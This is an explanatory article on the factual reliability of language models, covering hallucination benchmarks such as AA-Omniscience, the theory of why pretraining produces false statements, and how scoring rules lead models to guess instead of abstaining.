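# Factual reliability of language models in reports and analysis

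## What factual reliability means and how it is measured

The factual reliability of a language model is how far a reader can depend on its statements being true. It matters because people now use these models to write briefings, literature reviews, market analyses and other reports, and a false sentence in such a report usually has the same fluent, assured style as a true one. Researchers study where the false statements come from, how often they occur and how they can be caught.

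A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. It writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At this point it can continue documents well but is poor at answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, human preferences between answers, and graded tasks. The model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and not in a table of facts that a developer could correct line by line. That knowledge mostly stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data includes little or no text.

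Retrieval avoids some of this. Software fetches documents or data, often through a web search, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then use a page published that morning, though it still has to read the page correctly.

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model. A model can instead abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Whether it abstains at the right moments depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty of them are correct. Calibration is separate from knowledge, so a model that knows very little can still be well calibrated if its confidence is also low.

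### Four faults in one paragraph

"Error" covers several different things in a report. Take an invented paragraph about an invented town:

> The desalination plant at Port Ellery opened in 2021 and cost €80 million. It supplies 40% of the town's drinking water, according to the water board's 2024 annual report. Ana Ruiz is its director. Household water bills fell by 12% in the two years after the plant opened, so desalination has made the town's water cheaper.

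Now suppose the following about Port Ellery:

- The plant cost €110 million. The €80 million is simply a false statement.
- The 40% is correct, but the 2024 annual report gives only the plant's capacity and no share of supply. The sentence lacks citation support, because the source does not contain what the sentence credits to it.
- Ruiz left last spring and someone else now runs the plant. The statement was once true.
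- Bills did fall by 12%. But the national government began subsidising household water in 2021, and bills fell just as much in towns with no plant. This is a wrong conclusion from true statements.

Each fault needs its own check. A fact-checker needs a trustworthy record of the cost. They have to look for the 40% in the annual report itself, because finding it elsewhere wouldn't make the citation correct. They need a date as well as a source for the director's name, since any page from 2024 would confirm it. The claim about cheaper water would pass all of these checks because its figures are right. To find the fault in it, someone has to ask what else changed in 2021.

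The faults partly overlap. An out-of-date statement is false by the time anyone reads it, and a sentence with a bad citation makes a false claim about its source even if its claim about the world is right. Distinguishing the faults is still useful, mainly because the best-known tests of factual recall measure only false statements given in answer to short questions.

### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

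AA-Omniscience is a test of this kind, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. The team chose fields where people already use language models and precision matters. Together, the six domains account for 44% of US wages.

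An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then filtered and revised them. Each question had to have a short, exact and unique answer that only an expert would know. One draft question, about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 case before the Privy Council. The agent rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because it tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

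The model under test gets no documents and no search. It is instructed to give only the answer, and told that admitting it doesn't know is better than being wrong. A second model sorts each reply into one of four classes. If the right answer to a question about the heating value of coke is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted.

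Write *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Three measures follow:

- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model got right.
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct.
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

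The net score runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions count as zero. It exists because accuracy alone rewards guessing.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of holding back, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. It is easily misread as the share of the model's statements that are false, but the denominator leaves out everything the model got right.

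### Current scores, and why the rankings disagree

For version 1.1, the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, added new ones, and fixed ambiguous ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and most models score lower on version 1.1.

On Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting leads on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so out of 100 questions the model gets 79 right and 79 − 67 = 12 wrong, and it gives partial answers or abstains on the remaining 9. When the model doesn't answer correctly, it therefore gives a wrong answer more often than not, with a hallucination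 rate of 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium reasoning effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (at high) have the lowest hallucination rates on the same page, at 4% each. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, accordingly reported Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. But both Gemini configurations must trail Fable 5.2's best accuracy by at least about 13 points. Fable 5.2 at a lower setting ranks third on net score, with 64, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate and an accuracy above about 66% would have beaten that.

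Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If Carbon's accuracy is 65%, which is a generous assumption, then out of 100 questions it gets 65 right and one or two wrong, and mostly declines to answer the rest. Fable gets 79 right and 12 wrong. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable scores 67 and Carbon about 64. The two tie when a wrong answer loses about 1.3 points, and when it loses four, Carbon leads 59 to 31. If Carbon's accuracy were only 50%, the tie would come at about 2.9 points. Someone brainstorming could therefore reasonably choose Fable, and someone filing a court document could reasonably choose Carbon.

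Artificial Analysis uses a different weighting in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts twice as much as the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate). With those weights, a model with a 4% hallucination rate scores higher than Fable 5.2 on the two measures combined if its accuracy is above about 53%.

A reader of reports might care more about the share of a model's answers that are wrong, leaving out abstentions. For Fable this is about 12 in 91, or 13%, if the nine remaining responses were all abstentions. For Carbon, at 65% accuracy, it would be around 2%. Neither figure applies to ordinary writing, because the questions were chosen to be hard for models.

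A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it can answer almost none of the questions and declines the rest. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion parameters going by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the live page, at 8%. Results from the first version show the same difference between how much a model knows and how often it declines to answer. The last column of this table and the net scores marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

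| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | about −10 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | 31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | about −6 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 57% | 67 | 12 |

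GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but Grok 4 scored ten points higher because it guessed less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the launch results but less than half the accuracy of the leaders. Artificial Analysis reported in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness of the net score and suggest a half-point penalty as a possible fix. No model came close to declining every question, and even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of them.

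Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published weights, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. No single model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

Hallucination rates can also change fast. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy of its time but a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that later model's gains on the overall index partly to fewer hallucinations. The test version changed, so the last drop is hard to measure exactly, but a fall from 88% to 4% across the three models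 is too large for the change in questions alone to explain.

Testing a model's memory is useful even when the model can search, partly because it needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find pages about something else.

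### Right once and right every time

In AA-Omniscience, each model answers each question once. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the whole test ten times for a sample of models, the net score hardly changed, which suggests that a single run is enough to measure it. Individual answers may still flip between right and wrong from run to run, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net score.

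*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using questions that are easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Others involve following a formatting rule or noticing that an event in the question never happened. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, clause order or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original without tools. They then ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

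The ordinary score is the chance that a single try is right. The strict score is the chance that sixteen tries, four on each of the four questions in a family, are all right. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The strict score for the family is the product of this chance across its four questions. For example, a model that gets a question right five times out of six has an ordinary score of 83% on it, but the chance that four drawn tries are all correct is one third, because ten of the fifteen possible draws include the failure. If the model is perfect on the other three questions, its ordinary average for the family is 96% and its strict score is one third.

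The top five models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strict score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 95.6% to 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 from 93.4% to 73.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worst, falling from 68.7% to 18.6%. Nearly every model got at least one of the sixteen tries right in nearly every family.

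Kelly and colleagues attribute this more to inconsistency than to a lack of ability. That seems mostly right, but about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries. The other half came from questions it sometimes got right, and repeating a question would expose only this kind of failure. Rewording the question would work better, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family. Carbon's strict score was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures within a family were independent.

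Misreading of images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On the strict measure, the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This suggests that, in reports, figures a model reads off a chart are a greater concern than figures it copies from text. Another 8% of the errors came from models that answered the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise.

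These failure rates should not be taken as typical of everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. One unaided person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5's score on the full set. Nobody asked people the same questions repeatedly, so there is no comparable human strict score.

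### What short questions leave out

Small error rates add up over a long report. If a report makes 100 statements and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Independence is a crude assumption, since one misread source can make several sentences wrong. Still, a model with a nearly perfect score on single questions could make a false statement in most reports of that length.

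These measures don't transfer easily to reports. AA-Omniscience has a fixed list of questions, whereas the writer of a report chooses what to assert. A model writing a report can abstain by leaving a claim out. Calculating a hallucination rate would require counting those omissions, and nobody can count everything that a report might have covered. The AA-Omniscience prompt also invites the model to admit ignorance, while a request for a ten-page market analysis usually doesn't. A 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may well not hold when the prompt lacks that invitation.

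A test like AA-Omniscience could catch one fault in the Port Ellery paragraph, the wrong cost. It doesn't test citations. It barely tests how models handle facts that change over time, because its questions specify the version or year they are about, and fewer than 2% of those in the original set had answers that first became available in 2025. It asks for names, dates, numbers and similar facts, not conclusions. The questions are also all in English and rely heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, as Jackson and colleagues note.

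Some tests cover longer work, including cited reports written from web searches. Artificial Analysis runs one that starts from supplied documents, Harvey LAB-AA, which has 120 legal tasks across 24 practice areas. A panel of three judges grades each piece of work point by point, and the test also checks the work against the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it passes on every other point.

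## Why training on text produces false statements

Models pick up some falsehoods from false sentences in their training text, but pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence were true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for this. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

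A language model learns from many sentences about birthdays that a date follows "was born on". If the training text never gives a particular person's birthday, the model's best prediction is to spread the probability over all 365 dates. But when the model writes, it has to pick one date, which will nearly always be wrong.

Proving this formally takes more work, because some models make no errors. Examples are a model that always outputs "I don't know", one that repeats random sentences from its error-free training text, and one that has learned the exact probability of every sentence. Kalai and colleagues had to show why pretraining on a finite amount of text normally produces none of these.

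### Writing is at least as hard as classifying

Plausible strings are pieces of text that look reasonable, whether or not they are true. Each one belongs either to the set of valid strings *V* or to the set of errors *E*. If Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1, the sentence with that date is in *V* and the same sentence with any other date is in *E*. "I don't know" is also in *V*. For a string *x*, *p*(*x*) is its probability in the training text and *p̂*(*x*) is the probability that the trained model generates it. The training text is assumed to be error-free, so *p*(*E*) = 0.

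Kalai and colleagues describe an easier-looking task, "Is-It-Valid", in which a classifier must label a string as valid or as an error. Half the test strings come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are picked at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as the classifier by labeling a string *x* valid if *p̂*(*x*) is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of error strings, and an error otherwise.

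The theorem connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is *p̂*(*E*), the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test strings that the model labels wrongly when used as a classifier.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small whenever there are many ways to be wrong for each way to be right.
- δ is |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, where *T* is the set of strings with *p̂*(*x*) above 1/|*E*|. It measures miscalibration, by comparing how much of the model's output these strings make up with how much of the training distribution they make up.

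The proof matches classification mistakes to writing mistakes. If the model labels an error string as valid, it generates that string with probability above 1/|*E*|. The string's weight in the test is only 1/(2|*E*|), so the string adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The model can also label a true string as an error when it gives the string too little probability. Suppose such strings make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also puts 20% of its output on strings at or below the threshold. Each valid string in that group gets at most 1/|*E*|, and all of them together get at most |*V*|/|*E*|, which is very little, so the rest of the 20% must be errors.

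An invented example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose there are 100 people, real text mentions each one's birthday equally often, and the training text covers 80 of the birthdays. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The model memorises the 80 birthdays and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all dates for the other 20 people. Each of those guesses has a probability just below 1/36,400, so the model labels the 20 unseen true statements as errors, and err_iiv is 10%. The 80 memorised statements make up 80% of both the real text and the output, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

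The same model could avoid all errors by outputting "I don't know" instead of guessing, or by repeating the 80 known birthdays more often. In either case, the strings above the threshold would make up 100% of the output but only 80% of the real text. The model would then be miscalibrated, with a δ of 20%, and the bound would fall to about zero.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

Pretraining discourages a model from avoiding false statements by repeating only known facts. It trains the model to lower its cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over real text. In the invented example, a model that only repeats the 80 known birthdays assigns zero probability to the other 20 true statements, so its loss over real text is infinite.

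Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, give a more general derivation. Multiply the probability of every string in *T* by 1 + α, then rescale all probabilities so that they add up to one. The loss changes by

log(1 + α·*p̂*(*T*)) − *p*(*T*)·log(1 + α)

which is roughly α·(*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)) when α is close to zero. Unless the two shares are equal, some small change in α lowers the loss. If a model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and training continues until no small adjustment helps, δ must be near zero.

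Real models seem to behave at least roughly like this. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Calibration over four answer options isn't the same as calibration over whole statements, so this is only indirect support.

### Facts that appear once

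Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how much the training text leaves out. Suppose the text contains *N* mentions of people's birthdays. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention from the same source is about someone not covered by the first *N*. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

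A mention of a person's birthday would be new to someone who had read all the other *N* − 1 mentions only if that birthday appeared exactly once in the full text. The fraction of mentions for which this is true is the Good-Turing estimate, which equals the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. A fact with probability *q* adds *q*(1 − *q*)^(*N*−1) to the expected value of the estimate and *q*(1 − *q*)^*N* to the expected missing mass. Summed over all facts, the two expected values differ by at most 1/*N*.

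Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, picked at random, so the answers to other questions are no help. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof, which rests on a neat trick. Since the training text holds no information about the missing answers, one can imagine picking those answers after training has finished. Whatever labels the model gives to the candidate dates for a missing person, it will then be wrong half the time on average. So err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the theorem turns this back into the whole missing mass. With at least 99% probability,

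err ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* allows for luck in which facts the text happens to contain.

In the standard example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is an approximation that applies when there are many training examples. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of about 19% for a billion examples and only about 8% for a million, though the lower figure is mostly because the proof is loose at that size.

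The errors in the example concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text altogether. In the proof, a model can memorise a fact perfectly after seeing it once, and the once-seen facts are used only to estimate how often people with missing birthdays come up. The 20% figure assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Someone who asks only about obscure people could get far more wrong answers.

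Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random for the rest. Its error rate comes very close to the bound, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum in this setting. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't fix the problem, because the algorithm then abstains on unseen questions only as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time.

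For country capitals, the bound allows an error rate of zero because nearly every capital appears many times in the training text, and models do rarely get them wrong. Models also make few spelling errors, in this case because a modest number of regularities covers most spelling. A model can therefore reject "How kan eye help?" even if it has never seen that sentence. A good classifier can learn these regularities from examples, which makes its error rate, err_iiv, small.

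Some errors arise where there is a pattern but the model represents it badly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted 2 or 3 Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Language models process text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes it harder to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted 1.

The theory explains invented references to books and articles less well. Most publications appear in several places, such as an author's web page, a publication index and other papers' reference lists. Few should therefore be facts that appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation in the model could be the cause. That is plausible, but then the bound for once-seen facts does not explain this large class of errors.

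### Experiments on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between once-seen facts and false output on models small enough to let the researchers control how often each fact appeared in training. They trained bigram models, which pick each item using only the one before it, on lists of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen facts went from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists in the output rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below 100% partly because miscalibration rose too. The share of once-seen facts is therefore a good guide to which kinds of facts models get wrong, but it doesn't give the error rate.

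They then fine-tuned four small transformer models on invented biographies. In one of them, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated examples and so produced facts it had barely learned less often. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition, but would otherwise have kept improving slowly. The two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's assistants, hallucinated more after late repetition. Early repetition reduced their hallucinations by only 8–10%. The experiments are better evidence that calibration and false statements are linked than that repetition is a general remedy.

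### Statements that go beyond the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023) presented an earlier version of the theory in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which covered models that write without a prompt and never abstain. They showed that a calibrated model makes false statements at a rate close to the missing mass. For example, if half of the posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why appear only once in the training data, about half of the posts that a calibrated model generates on this subject should be false. This version left open whether a model could avoid hallucination simply by being badly calibrated.

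Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replaced calibration with a simpler property, a model's innovation rate, which is the probability that it generates a statement absent from its training text. All the training text is true in this framework, so every false statement is an innovation. They also proved that the reverse almost holds. A model that innovates at all has a positive hallucination rate with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and |*U*| is the number of statements absent from the text.

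The model can't tell true statements from false ones when neither appear in its training text, and nearly all such unseen statements are false. If it spreads its probability over many of them, most of it lands on falsehoods, and if it concentrates on one, that statement is almost certainly false. Bad calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making statements that aren't in its training text.

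This closes a gap in the earlier bounds. Kalai and Vempala's weaker set of assumptions requires only that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, their bound includes an error term that grows with the size of the training text, and it guarantees nothing once there are about |*U*|/*K* training examples. This leaves open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. They could rule that out only by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency.

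Das and Srivastava showed, without that extra assumption, that with probability at least 1 − ε, the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate times 1 − *K*/(ε|*U*|). If one statement in a thousand could be true (*K*/|*U*| = 0.001), then with probability at least 95%, at least 98% of the model's innovations are false, however large the training text is.

The result is weaker when stated in terms of missing mass, which is divided by *K* + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 20%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate is at most 0.00002%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. So the paper is more informative about whether falsehoods occur than about how often missing facts cause them.

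The framework also treats every new statement as a blind guess, but real models write many new sentences that are true, including paraphrases and correct sums. Das and Srivastava found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together in simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. However, the judges only decided whether each output could pass as a review, so this is weak evidence about factual errors.

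### Why a finished system can do better

A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give the simple example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions in the database, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculations such as "3 + 8", and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of ordinary text. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, explains that language models can also avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain.

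Post-training can make a model guess less. The 4% hallucination rates of the two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience suggest that developers can remove much of the guessing, at least when the prompt invites abstention. Models still guess after post-training partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining. Retrieval helps by supplying facts missing from the training text. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the retrieved documents as an addition to that text. On this view, the system can still produce falsehoods when it goes beyond both.

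The other simplifications mostly make the theory too optimistic. Real training text contains errors, people ask questions that don't resemble the text, and the same fact can be worded in many ways. Treating facts as arbitrary may make the theory too pessimistic, because few real facts are completely arbitrary. For example, a model can use the date someone graduated to narrow down their year of birth. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their assumptions may fail for facts with a mild pattern of this kind.

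The theory also applies poorly to long reports, because it counts a response as one error whether it contains one falsehood or ten.

### Rare facts in current models

Models also fail on facts that their training text does contain, especially rare ones. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted, for each question, the pretraining documents that mention the people, places or things in both the question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents. Retrieval made accuracy less dependent on the number of documents.

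*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a single formula that predicts a model's factual recall from its size and how often a topic occurs.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measured storage and recall separately in frontier models and found that they had stored rare facts at close to the same rate as popular ones. But the models were much less likely to recall a stored fact directly, without reasoning first, if it was rare. Researchers had usually attributed failures on rare facts to limited capacity, meaning that the model had never stored the fact. If these findings are right, making models larger won't be enough, and developers will need methods that improve recall. Poor recall could also explain some of the invented references, since a model may have stored a title and still fail to produce it.

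A model writing from memory is therefore more likely to get obscure details wrong than general statements. The fact that desalination removes salt from seawater appears in thousands of documents, while the cost of the plant at Port Ellery might appear in a few local documents, or in none that reached the training text.

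## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that tends to make plausible guesses after pretraining could still learn to withhold them. It often doesn't, partly because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Guessing as the best strategy

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point, so guessing is better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question scored this way, provided the number of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them. Whatever the model believes about which answers are accepted, at least one must have some chance of being accepted,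 so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Developers use test scores to choose between models, training methods and data. A method that makes a model abstain more often tends to lower its accuracy score, which gives developers a reason to drop the method.

Two OpenAI models show how scoring by accuracy alone distorts a comparison. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever abstained. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only right answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini then had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy had risen by 5.8 percentage points and its error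 rate by 55.9. Only about 9% of its extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it had little chance of getting right.

The same researchers reviewed the mid-2025 versions of ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam for expert knowledge. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions still give a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6 out of 10, and an unhelpful answer, which probably includes "I don't know", 3 or 4. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination, because even a model that is always wrong can be well calibrated.

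Scoring has changed a little since then, for example in Artificial Analysis' overall index, which gives some weight to the hallucination rate.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The classic remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*) = (1 + *L*)*p* − *L*

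Guessing has an expected score above zero only when the model's confidence *p* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% confident should therefore abstain, because guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so its threshold is 50%. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%.

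A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving *t* points for abstaining and none for an error. If the threshold *t* is 75%, a model that is 60% confident earns an average of 0.6 points by guessing and 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the scores used in the version with penalties, so the best strategy is the same in both.

All of this assumes the model estimates *p* well. If it is right half the time when it is "80% confident", it will answer many questions it should not.

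No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rule. A good model would then guess when the rule favors guessing and hold back when the penalty for errors is high. Co-author Santosh Vempala calls this behavioral calibration in a talk on the work.

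### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. They used SimpleQA and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was a consistency check in which a model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and otherwise says "I don't know".

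The researchers ran the test both with the scoring rule hidden and with it stated, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. When the stated penalty was 0, abstaining could not raise the score, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The table gives the mean scores for penalties of 0 and 1. With a penalty of 0, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | Consistency check | Rule hidden, no penalty | Rule hidden, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
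|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

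With the rule hidden, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. But judging from the two hidden-rule columns, it also reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of all questions to 14%, while accuracy fell by seven percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro had a worse trade-off, with wrong answers falling by 19 points and accuracy by ten.

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, the improvement is partly by design, because the check then chose between two guesses instead of abstaining. A model can make this switch only if it is told the rule. But the check also improved scores at a penalty of 1 when the rule was hidden, so much of the benefit comes from penalizing errors at all. Stating the rule also keeps the check from lowering plain accuracy.

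In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold in the stated rule rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

The experiment is about which techniques a test would favor, and it did not involve training a model on open rubrics. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no room for hedged answers such as "I would guess". The last limitation matters for reports, where a careful writer often hedges a claim instead of leaving it out.

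Users can tell a model in the prompt how its answers will be scored. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that ask for a confidence rating, state the points for each outcome and include some principles about truthfulness. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence was above 70%. After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess to see what it had withheld.

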